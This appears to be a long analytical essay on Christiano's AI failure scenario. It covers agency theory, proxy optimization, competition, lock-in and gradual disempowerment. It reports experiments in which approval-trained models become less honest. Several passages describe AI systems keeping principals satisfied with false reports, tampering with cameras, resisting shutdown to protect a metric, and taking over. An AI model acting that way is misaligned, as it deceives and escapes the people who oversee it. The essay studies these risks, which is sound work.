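Another reader thought the average was the wrong measure. Suppose 100 kingdoms each have $100, and smarter advisers raise 99 of them to $110 but steal everything from the last. The average rises to $108.90, so Hanson is right about the typical child. But a good average is not very reassuring if the question is whether at least one powerful AI system will turn on its principal and do great damage. As Armstrong argued, how much damage one betrayal can do depends on the institutions around it.

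### What the agency models leave out

In February 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published a review of the principal-agent literature to find out whether it counted against Christiano's scenario. They asked him whether the scenario required extremely high agency rents. He said that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively richer, and that humans, until then the only superpower, would then have a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

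A gradual loss of influence can look like prosperity. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth and humans with 99%, and that AI-held wealth grows by 10% a year while human-held wealth grows by 5%. After about 99 years, each side owns half. Humans are then roughly 125 times richer than at the start, and delegating has not made them poorer in any year.

Carlier and Davidson conclude that agency models allow for AI systems earning some rents but can't predict what the systems would do with them. The main loss in Christiano's scenario comes later, when the systems use their wealth to shape the future or to fight. Carlier and Davidson also think Hanson's reading was reasonable, because Christiano's 2019 essay contains phrases such as "People really will be getting richer for a while", which suggest that things later get worse in absolute terms.

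They also checked how well the models fit AI. After searching extensively and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Hanson was right that such models exist, but two papers are a weak basis for general conclusions. Results in this field also depend heavily on the details of each model, so a model in which salespeople earn modest rents may have little bearing on AI.

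Carlier and Davidson also put a hypothetical case to the microeconomist Daniel Garrett. Suppose a principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide and assumes that the only way to do so is to capture carbon. The system finds a chemical reaction that also reduces carbon dioxide, but indirectly kills everyone. Garrett said that anyone could easily write down such a model. Economists may have paid the case little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. Garrett warned against taking the literature to show that perverse outcomes like this can't happen.

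The size of the rents is still uncertain. More complex tasks, which are harder to monitor, tend to produce larger rents. But owners can copy a trained system cheaply, so they could make several copies compete for the same job and choose the one that demands least. Carlier and Davidson, replying to Armstrong, argue that people who couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems would promptly realize this and stop using them. That is plausible for a system that openly breaks its agreements, but less so for one that keeps its principal satisfied with false reports.

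Hanson has good grounds in the literature to doubt that delegation alone would ruin people, but much weaker grounds to doubt the version Christiano defends, in which people get richer and still lose control.

### Paying for the part you can measure

One branch of agency theory comes much closer to Part I. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied agents who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

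In the model, an agent doesn't mind working a certain number of hours, or how those hours are divided between a measured and an unmeasured task. If the principal pays a bonus for the measured task, an hour spent on it earns more than an hour spent on the other, so the agent spends all their time on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of the kind they consider is a fixed wage with no bonus. The agent will still work the hours they don't mind working, and will divide them as the principal asks.

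A more capable agent can do either more good or more harm. Suppose, for example, that the value of some work equals the measured hours multiplied by the unmeasured hours. Doubling the agent's capacity lets it do 20 hours' worth of work in 10 hours.

| Case | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Doubled capacity, same split | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Doubled capacity, worse split | 19.8 | 0.2 | about 4 |

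Hanson's argument requires something like the middle row, where the new agent neglects the unmeasured task no more than the old one did and value quadruples. To show that people end up worse off in absolute terms, Christiano's argument requires the last row. In that row, measured hours more than double, so any report based on them looks excellent, but value falls by more than half.

The result in the last row requires a large shift away from unmeasured work. With doubled capacity, value drops below its original level only if the unmeasured share of the work falls from 10% to under about 2.3%. With ten times the capacity, that share has to fall below about 0.09%. A more capable system can therefore neglect more of the unmeasured work before value drops below its original level, which supports Hanson. But if an AI system ignores the unmeasured task completely, the value is zero at any capacity.

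History so far looks more like the middle row. Garfinkel pointed out to Carlier and Davidson that since the industrial revolution people have used more proxies and optimized them more heavily, while life has kept improving. He thought this counted against Part I. This trend is good evidence about human organizations, where employees usually do some of the unmeasured work without being asked.

Organizations also limit the damage, often by keeping bonuses weak, which Holmstrom and Milgrom think is a sensible response to poor measurement. For instance, home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to the buyers' greater ability to specify and check quality. An employer can also give one worker the easily measured tasks and strong incentives,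 and give another the remaining tasks and a fixed wage. It can also restrict what employees do on the side, so that fewer activities compete for their attention.

A fixed wage has no obvious equivalent for an AI system. It works for human agents because they will do some of the job without a bonus and follow instructions about how to do it. A system trained by rewarding whatever scores well has in effect been on a strong bonus scheme from the start. A developer could give the score less weight, but the system would then need some other reason to do the unmeasured work. That comes close to requiring intent alignment, which Part I assumes people have failed to achieve. Splitting up jobs and restricting what a system may do are easier to apply to AI.

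Minimum standards may help too. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model in which maximizing a proxy pushes every feature left out of it to its lowest possible level. Whether that does harm depends on where people start and how low that level is. In one example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and somebody maximizes happiness alone. Total value ends at about 4.25 whether the world starts with 2 units of each or 3. That is a slight gain from 4 in the first case and a loss of almost a third from 6 in the second.

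In the hours example, a rule that guaranteed one unmeasured hour would give 19 × 1 = 19, more than twice the original value. Building codes and hospital staffing rules are attempts to set such minimums, but minimums are hard to enforce for something nobody can measure well. A rule that nurses must spend ten minutes with each patient, for example, can't ensure that the nurses are kind.

### How hard competition pushes

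In a January 2021 critique, Ngo argued that most organizations can protect unmeasured work without putting themselves at serious risk. He asked what would make a police department give AI systems so much power that they could deceive and coerce people in ways the department didn't want. He argued that voters already hardly scrutinize laws, and that more public influence over the police, the military or the bureaucracy would be an improvement. He considered such institutions almost invulnerable to excessive optimization.

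Companies face more pressure, but Ngo thought the largest had plenty of resources beyond what they needed to survive, noting that the biggest technology companies often held cash reserves of several hundred billion dollars. Governments can also punish companies that cause serious harm, and they already regulate finance, healthcare and education heavily to prevent much smaller risks than those in Part I. If AI made society very rich, people could overlook even more inefficiency.

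Ngo also doubted that companies succeed by optimizing a metric. He argued that economies grow mainly through innovation and exploration, and that innovation is especially hard to measure. Companies might have to maximize efficiency if technology stagnated, but the scenario assumes dramatic progress in AI. Ngo expected races to the bottom in a few areas, such as addictive newsfeeds. He was less sure about competition between countries, though he thought a military advantage would probably depend on a few key technologies and wouldn't require a government to remake all of society.

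These are good reasons to doubt that competition will force every institution to adopt harmful systems quickly, but weaker reasons to doubt that institutions will adopt them voluntarily. A company with a large reserve doesn't have to replace its purchasing department with AI, but it may do so anyway because the system is cheaper and its results look good. Regulation has a similar limit, because a bank regulator who asks for evidence of harm gets little of it from a system that is good at producing clean reports.

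In March 2026 Ngo returned to economic reasoning about AI in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*. He uses "autonomy" to mean roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. He argues that the benefits of efficiency are easy to count, while the value of autonomy is longer-term and harder to express in economic terms. One of his examples is free trade. The United States moved much of its manufacturing abroad because it was cheaper, and now even most of its military supply chains depend on production in China.

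The post groups Hanson and Christiano together as influential thinkers who often use economic abstractions to forecast AI. Ngo objects that economists tend to ask what is rational at the margin, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. Armstrong had made much the same complaint about Hanson's advisers. Ngo also suggests that economic factors may matter more in the short term, while institutions are stable, and that politics will matter more in the long term, especially once AI systems can wield political power.

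Ngo doesn't retract or mention his 2021 critique in the post. The two pieces are compatible, since slack is part of what allows a group to stay autonomous. But the newer one gives more reason to expect that people will trade their independence for efficiency one sensible decision at a time, which makes the adoption step easier to believe. Ngo also credits economically minded forecasters with predicting how AI would spread through society and how much money investors would put into it.

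Several commenters on *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* thought Ngo was attacking an outdated version of economics. One pointed out that a theory of repeated dealings can already account for credible threats and promises. Another thought economists had absorbed many of his points long ago. Ngo answered that people defer too much to economic concepts because they come with formal models, even when the models leave out something important.

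### If every system serves its owner

Critch's production web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives competition a larger role than Part I does. He believes the production web could end in disaster even if each AI system served its owner quite well. If he is right, the failure doesn't require the first of the six steps, because competition would cause the disaster without a large gap between what systems pursue and what their owners want.

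Christiano questioned this in the comments. He argued that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would then use the proceeds to benefit the shareholders, who would presumably want to stay alive. He asked at what point the firm would stop doing what they wanted, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board.

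Critch answered with a story about board meetings. At first an automated chief executive checks in regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to check in less often. The system warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. As in the example of the two kingdoms, each board chooses reasonably given what its rivals are doing, and they all end up worse off.

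Christiano thought that a system was clearly misaligned if it kept its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really wanted, and that alignment research was meant to prevent exactly this. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. He expected companies to make their systems reliable enough to benefit their own stakeholders, and then to deploy them before they were reliable enough to keep humanity safe.

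They disagreed partly about a word, but also about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny compared with the output of an advanced economy. In his example, most of the world saves and reinvests 99% of its income while you save 95%. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, your share falls by only about a third, which helps his case. He added that taxes typically move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

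Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans was tiny, but he worried that in the early stages, a group that cares only about power might gain an advantage by moving faster. Its methods would then spread as other groups copied them or invested in it to keep up. Christiano didn't think Critch had explained why such a group would be better at gaining influence than people who care about human welfare and also invest for the future.

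Shulman doubted that governments would stand by. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, and China's was above $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. Such governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them, a few leaders could force a slowdown and would have every reason to. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought this unlikely.

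One participant replied that leaders might overrate their AI advisers. A system that performs well in many fields could still be poor at bargaining in a military crisis, and could commit its country to automatic retaliation after mistakenly judging this to be safe. Shulman thought a system powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the danger.

Another reader suggested that much depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can correct a system in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and a board that skips the check-in could reverse that choice. If a proper check takes a large fraction of the work that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better, and Critch's boards would be competing over whether to do the alignment work at all. Nobody has shown that competition alone would lead to extinction if every system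 were honest with its owner and gave warning in time, so the adoption step still depends on the gap step before it.

### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for approval makes language models less honest. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes people sacrifice things they value.

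They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two versions of each message. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people, each with their own biography, who commented on both versions and picked one.

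El and Zou then used this feedback in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. Afterwards a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for several kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

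| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist campaign language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The exception was the rate of disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by more than a quarter even as the simulated audience came to like the posts more.

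The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic than these rates. Its 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The "gain in sales" means simulated customers chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's about 56% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

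The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic details such as age, income and education, populist language and product misrepresentation still rose on average. Campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Whether populist language belongs on the list is debatable, since a human politician can use it sincerely.

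The researchers tested one result on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch, which is close to its success rate with the simulated customers. So the training also made its pitches more appealing to people. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. None of them received a watch case, found that it wasn't silicone, and then returned it or left an angry review.

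The experiment therefore shows that training for approval can make a model somewhat less honest, even when its instructions forbid this. It doesn't show how a market would respond, because it had no refunds, reputations, lawsuits or regulators. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the problem. They also met one institutional check when OpenAI's safeguards rejected their attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task through the company's service. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

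## Whether the loss of control would be permanent, and how bad it would be

A society could adopt AI systems that optimize for bad measures, fail to correct them for twenty years, and then recover, as countries have recovered from wars and depressions. That would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe. Part I does not describe human extinction, so its scenario would be an existential catastrophe only if the loss of control were permanent and the resulting world were far worse than it could have been.

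Clarke mentions a possible exception to this requirement, since a temporary failure could make other catastrophes more likely. He imagines a health system that recommends a complete lockdown to minimize short-term deaths in a pandemic, but the lockdown's slower effects on mental health and prosperity eventually cause more deaths. A society weakened in this way might cope badly with the next crisis. Clarke left this possibility for future work and concentrated on lock-in.

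### Five mechanisms

In September 2020 Clarke listed five mechanisms that could keep people from regaining influence. The first is collective action problems, in which each actor gains by carrying on even though everyone would be better off if they all stopped. His example is the predictive software used by US police departments, which he describes as biased against people of colour. A chief who gives it up must hire more staff or accept worse crime figures, which could damage the chief's career. Shah wasn't sure this was a good example. If the software reduces crime at a lower cost, people with a long view might prefer it to human officers with biases of their own. Clarke accepted the point but added that using such software now could entrench it, or set a precedent for more capable systems that do more harm.

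In regulatory capture, people who profit from the systems win over the officials who might restrain them. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to introduce new rules in 2019.

Genuine ambiguity means informed people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Clarke compares this to the debate over whether the side effects of capitalism will become catastrophic before growth produces the technology to deal with them. Defenders of the AI systems would also have an advantage, since they could point to rising figures while their critics had only a vague sense that life could be better.

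Once people depend on AI, stopping its use becomes too disruptive. Clarke expects that if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid and try to discredit the research, but would be unlikely to give up electricity. Loss of skills deepens the dependence. If AI systems do most legal and medical work, most law and medical schools will close, and eventually few people will be able to do the work themselves.

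Finally, the AI systems may hinder the repair. They could do this unintentionally, by changing what people see and want. Clarke cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms built to maximize clicks push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Systems could also resist deliberately. A system that keeps the public's reported sense of security high has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because shutdown would lower that reported sense. A capable system could divide a reform movement over side issues or cut the funding for research into better AI.

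Shah expected lock-in mainly because of dependence and opposition, and thought collective action problems, capture and ambiguity mattered less. This seems right, because those three explain why people would respond late, and a late response can still succeed.

Dependence is a weaker barrier than the electricity example suggests, though. Countries that depend on electricity have still closed many coal-fired power stations, because they could build other sources first. A society that can't function without AI might likewise replace one AI system with a better one, unless nobody could tell which was better or the existing systems resisted.

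How much the AI systems would resist depends on what kind of systems they are. An AI police service that only tries to minimize that day's complaints has no reason to spend years persuading the public that complaining is pointless. Clarke thinks people's prospects are better with limited systems like this. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, replied that companies and governments have strong incentives to build systems that plan far ahead, because such systems bring them money and power in the short term.

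### Three precedents

Clarke then looked for cases in which these mechanisms had already done lasting damage, such as climate change. Power companies gain in the short term by burning fossil fuels. Scientists did not reach a consensus on human-caused warming until the 1990s, and BP, Shell, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total spent €251 million lobbying the European Union in the decade after 2010. The case is good evidence that people can know about a problem and still act too slowly, but poor evidence that an economic system can become irreversible. Coal plants can be closed, although their owners may resist, and the lasting damage comes from the physics of the climate, as Clarke points out.

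Farming arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years. Denser populations suffered more epidemics, farm work strained people's bodies, and a few starchy foods replaced a varied diet, though researchers dispute the evidence on nutrition. Farming communities still displaced foragers because they were more numerous. After some generations they couldn't go back, since hunting and gathering would no longer feed them all and they had probably lost some of the skills. This is a good example of dependence, but people remained in charge throughout. Any decline in living conditions also wasn't permanent, because farming eventually supported the cities, science and medicine that made life much better.

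The colonization of New Zealand is the closest match. In 1769 Māori were the only people there. They sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because tribes with guns devastated those without them in the Musket Wars. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Māori were at first better off in absolute terms, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were established, they broke land agreements, confiscated more land under an 1863 law, and fought wars to keep control. By 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future.

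Shah thought this fitted Part I surprisingly well. But the British arrived with their own goals, government and army, whereas people train AI systems and can test them before giving them power. The analogy therefore holds only if training goes wrong in ways the tests miss. The loss has not been entirely permanent either. Since 1975 a tribunal has investigated breaches of the treaty, and governments have paid compensation and returned some land, though largely on terms the state sets.

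Clarke chose all three cases because the mechanisms had operated in them, and he listed a search for cases in which they had failed as future work. Such cases exist. In his January 2021 critique, Ngo pointed out that the treatment of slaves, women and non-Europeans had improved over the last few centuries, although they had started with little power. The change often brought heavy losses for those in charge, as it did for Britain when it ended the slave trade and for the United States in its civil war. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although manufacturers had resisted regulation. The mechanisms would be alarming if they led to lock-in three times out of six, but much less so if it was three out of sixty, and you can't tell which is closer from three examples chosen for ending badly.

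Clarke argues that AI would make lock-in more likely than it was in his precedents because, for the first time, the economy would not need most people. AI-generated misinformation could also distract people trying to understand the problem, even if nobody believed it. He is less sure about the effect of faster AI progress. People might unite against a fast-moving danger in a way they haven't against climate change, which is slow, but they would have less time to fix it. He guesses that faster progress is worse on balance, but calls the historical evidence far from decisive.

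### Replacing the faulty systems

Ngo thought Christiano needed to explain why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the faulty systems with better ones. Christiano answered that they could keep working and still fail, because the problem might be very hard or even impossible. He also thought money might not help much. Even if the world had been spending a billion dollars a year on alignment in 2021, much of it could have gone to irrelevant work.

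His most important reason was speed. He found it quite plausible that large investments in alignment would come only five to ten years before a "singularity", a period of explosive growth driven by AI. Clarke recalls that Christiano once expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, the world would go through 50 to 500 years' worth of industrial change during a reform that took five years.

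After the explosion, people might try to replace the systems and fail. Or they might never try, because everything would look fine to them even though they had permanently lost the ability to perceive or affect the real world, especially beyond Earth. Christiano said he was wrong to leave this period out of the essay, which he had done because he thought the damage would already be irreversible by then. Ngo said the omission explained part of his own confusion.

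The case for permanence therefore depends heavily on explosive growth, an assumption that Christiano barely mentions in *What failure looks like*. Readers who expect such growth have reason to fear that there will be little time for repairs. There is much less reason to fear this if AI spreads through the economy over fifty years, and Christiano agreed that the story would justifiably sound very different to a reader who expects that.

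Shulman doubted that a partly aligned world could last. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, he thought, people would immediately use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as manipulative newsfeeds. If people had already lost the power to undo things, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He could also imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems. One participant replied that partly aligned systems asked to solve alignment might aim at the wrong thing. The participant added that people would need to check the systems' solutions, and if they could, supervising AI would have been relatively easy in the first place.

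Ngo was also uncertain how strongly rivalry would keep governments from slowing down, as it does in Part I. In 2021 the United States did not seem to him very concerned about falling behind China, and he expected many people to want to slow a bewildering rate of change. He thought that even in a new cold war, governments that wanted growth would intervene more in their economies, which would curb some harmful competition. Christiano replied that China was already high on the list of concerns for US policymakers, especially in defence. The US government's October 2022 restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China support his view. But slowing down puts a country at a disadvantage only if its rival does not slow down too, so rivals could still slow down together if each could check that the other was keeping to the agreement.

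### Four possible worlds

Even a permanent loss of control could leave people in very different conditions. Clarke found that readers were confused about which of these Part I describes, and set out four possibilities. The "cosmic endowment" in the table is all the resources humanity could one day reach in space.

| World | Daily life compared with today | Influence over the long future |
|---|---|---|
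| Humans slowly die out, as insect species do now | Much worse | None |
| People are free of disease and ageing, but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities | Worse | Little or none |
| Human values are one force among many | Better | Use of about 1% of the cosmic endowment |
| AI systems pursue proxies that people corrected along the way | Much better | Less than the full endowment |

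Clarke thought Christiano had the world with 1% of the endowment in mind, but didn't see why that world was the most likely. Shah's version is similar, with great lives for everyone alive, but the six or so people he asked about it all imagined daily life getting worse. Though the sample is tiny and informal, it suggests that people who agree the scenario is dangerous may be worried about quite different things.

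Shulman and Christiano also disagreed about violence. Christiano had conceded to Shulman that a machine takeover would follow fairly soon, but he did not expect killing early in Part I. He thought developers could probably train systems to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and that those videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong, because the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow.

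Shulman responded by quoting Christiano's earlier warning that a system trained this way could tamper with the cameras. Christiano answered that he was describing the most likely failure. He expected people to solve alignment, so he thought the most likely failures were near misses, in which people had solved enough of it to prevent tampering and killing for a long time. Someone who expects alignment to go badly wrong would picture a much bloodier failure.

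Hobson doubted that a mild outcome would stay mild. In Hobson's view, most ways of arranging the world contain no living humans, so people will survive only if some powerful system works to keep them alive, which a system aimed at low crime figures does not do. Hobson accepted that people might survive for a time, possibly decades.

Among the many posts that link to *What failure looks like* is one from February 2024 titled *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk (and alignment is not the solution)*. Whether a denial like this is correct depends on which world Part I leads to, and on what makes a future good. Slow extinction is an existential catastrophe on any ordinary definition. In a world where people live better than today but can use only 1% of the endowment, the answer depends on how you count:

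- If only the welfare of people on Earth matters, this world is an improvement on the present.
- If value is proportional to the resources that serve human values, and the AI systems do nothing worthwhile with the rest, humanity has lost 99% of its potential.
- If the AI systems' use of the other 99% is half as valuable as humanity's would have been, the loss is 49.5%.
- If the first few resources matter most, because a thousand good planets are not much better than a hundred, the loss could be small.

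Christiano can call a future in which people live comfortably a catastrophe because he cares about humanity's share of influence. A reader who cares mainly about how people's lives go can accept all his predictions about that future and reasonably disagree that it would be a catastrophe.

### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues gave another argument for permanence, one that doesn't require AI systems to seek power. They argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need people to function. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to educate their citizens and grant them some say. Firms need workers, whose wages make them customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP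 goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Even brutal systems have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs.

AI could end states' dependence on taxing their citizens' work. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits instead has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. People who have lost their economic power would therefore find it hard to win it back through politics or culture. They could also notice the danger late, because in a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while before they collapse.

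Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In the absolute kind, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential.

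This adds a reason, missing from Clarke's case, why past reforms may be a poor guide. The societies that ended slavery or extended the vote still needed people to work, fight and pay taxes.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 2020 review of agency models, was not persuaded that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) pointed out that people who lose their wages can still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied systems could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Wealth would then become concentrated among a few people, but humans would still own it. He also couldn't see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose control while truthful AI advisers were warning them. He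 guessed that all humans losing power despite alignment being solved was about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson also doubted that the loss would be permanent, because people would understand a gradual problem much better once it had begun and could use powerful AI to help solve it. Like Shulman, he questioned whether AI would stay partly aligned for long, since millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking over 100 times as fast as a person, could work on alignment for years during the decline.

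Kulveit replied that capital is only as safe as the state that enforces property rights. Another defender of the paper added that a worker who loses their savings can still earn money, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Kulveit also argued that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in what the taxes are or how the money is spent.

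A critic objected that kings lost their power through force or the fear of it. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to the others. If that is the right precedent, it suggests a violent AI takeover rather than a gradual loss of power. The critic granted that ideas also played some part, since the French court read Voltaire, who was wittier than the writers on its own side. AI systems might win people over similarly, but even if only 1% of AI-made content were on humanity's side, that might be enough to produce material as entertaining as the rest.

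Davidson also tried to build a stronger case for the view he was criticizing. In his version, AI systems don't seek power but are not well aligned either. To compete, people must deploy systems that give them a little value and divert more than 99% to the systems' own ends. Companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down the danger. Rival countries can't agree to stop, because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to establish trust. Because nobody is dying, people have little selfish reason to act. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely on such a scale.

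Davidson compares this kind of threat to Part I. In his version, the outcomes most likely to last are the ones that hurt living people least, because people who can't afford food have far more reason to fight back than comfortable people who are losing only the distant future. This is a serious problem for anyone who measures the loss by people's welfare, but a much smaller one for anyone who measures it by people's share of the future.

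In a comment on Kulveit's forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett, one of the Mechanize founders, suggested that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial ethical perspective. Groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and few people regret that the industrial revolution weakened the aristocracy. But the aristocrats' power passed to other people, whose lives improved. If AI systems used the future only to keep complaint figures low, nobody would benefit in this way unless the systems themselves had lives worth living.

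## Whether signs of the failure have already appeared

The critic who told the story of Dantzig's diet in December 2019 also objected that a gradual failure should start to show well before machines can do everything people can. Companies were already using a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s, but the critic saw no particular evidence that Part I was under way, and asked how capable AI would have to be before anyone should expect to notice it.

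Shah replied that AI still had a very minor economic impact. He also thought one early sign was that people worried about bias in classifiers, programs that sort people or things into categories, but nobody could measure how fair a classifier was.

His first reply was reasonable in 2019, since a decade without signs of the failure was about equally likely whether or not Part I would later come true. The reply gets weaker as AI spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, writes that AI agents working together are pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. Shah's threshold would delay the test until AI does more than 90% of the economy's work, when it might be too late to act on the result.

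Fairness is hard to measure partly because reasonable measures of it conflict. Suppose a tool predicts which released prisoners will reoffend. In group A, 50 out of 100 people reoffend, and in group B, 20 out of 100. In both groups the tool flags 80% of those who reoffend and 20% of those who don't, so its error rates are equal. But 40 of the 50 people it flags in group A reoffend, compared with 16 of the 32 it flags in group B. A flag is therefore right 80% of the time in group A and 50% in group B, and a developer has to decide whether equal error rates or equally accurate flags matter more.

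Unfair classifiers give some support to the gap step, because raising a tool's accuracy is much easier than settling what fairness requires. They don't support concealment, since biased AI was already a public controversy in 2019. Police officers and judges were also biased before they had software, and their fairness was no easier to measure. You would expect unfair classifiers both in the early stages of Part I and in a world where people repair such faults slowly and imperfectly.

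### Russell's claim about social media

Another participant in the 2019 discussion suggested social media as possible evidence of Part I, and pointed out that real evidence of it would also weaken the comparison with Dantzig, whose failed diets harmed nobody.

Stuart Russell argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does better by making people more predictable than by showing them what they already like. In politics, he says, this means making them more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Russell again listed this kind of manipulation among the risks of existing AI systems. He is more cautious in *If We Succeed* (2022), where he describes such manipulation as something a machine *may* do, much as propaganda shapes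 what people want.

Whether an algorithm gains by changing people depends on how long a period it optimizes over. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day. The user clicks on 10 a day if the posts are ordinary. If they are extreme, the user clicks on only 8 a day for the first 30 days, but then comes to share their views and clicks on 15. Over 100 days, ordinary posts get 1,000 clicks and extreme posts get 1,290. An algorithm that maximizes today's clicks will therefore choose ordinary posts, while one that maximizes clicks over 100 days will choose extreme ones.

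If extreme posts get 12 clicks a day from the start, both algorithms will choose them, so a feed full of extreme posts doesn't show that the algorithm gained clicks by changing its users. A participant in a later Effective Altruism Forum debate about Russell's claim made this point, guessing that training would select the same algorithm even if extreme posts had no effect on anyone's views, because such posts get clicks in the short term.

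There is some evidence that platforms have used methods that take later rewards into account. Another participant found a paper in which Facebook experimented with reinforcement learning of this kind to decide when to send notifications. The paper didn't analyse whether this changed what users wanted. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that any recommender trained over a long horizon has a direct incentive to shift its users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. It proposes that designers estimate these shifts before launch, using a model trained on users' past behaviour, and penalize shifts that go beyond what would have happened naturally. The method worked in simulations, which shows that the incentive makes sense in theory but not that real feeds have shifted users' preferences in this way.

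### Why Christiano and Ngo were less worried about feeds

Christiano compared Facebook's newsfeed to a toaster. He would not count today's feeds as a small version of Part I, because improving them would not necessarily polarize people more.

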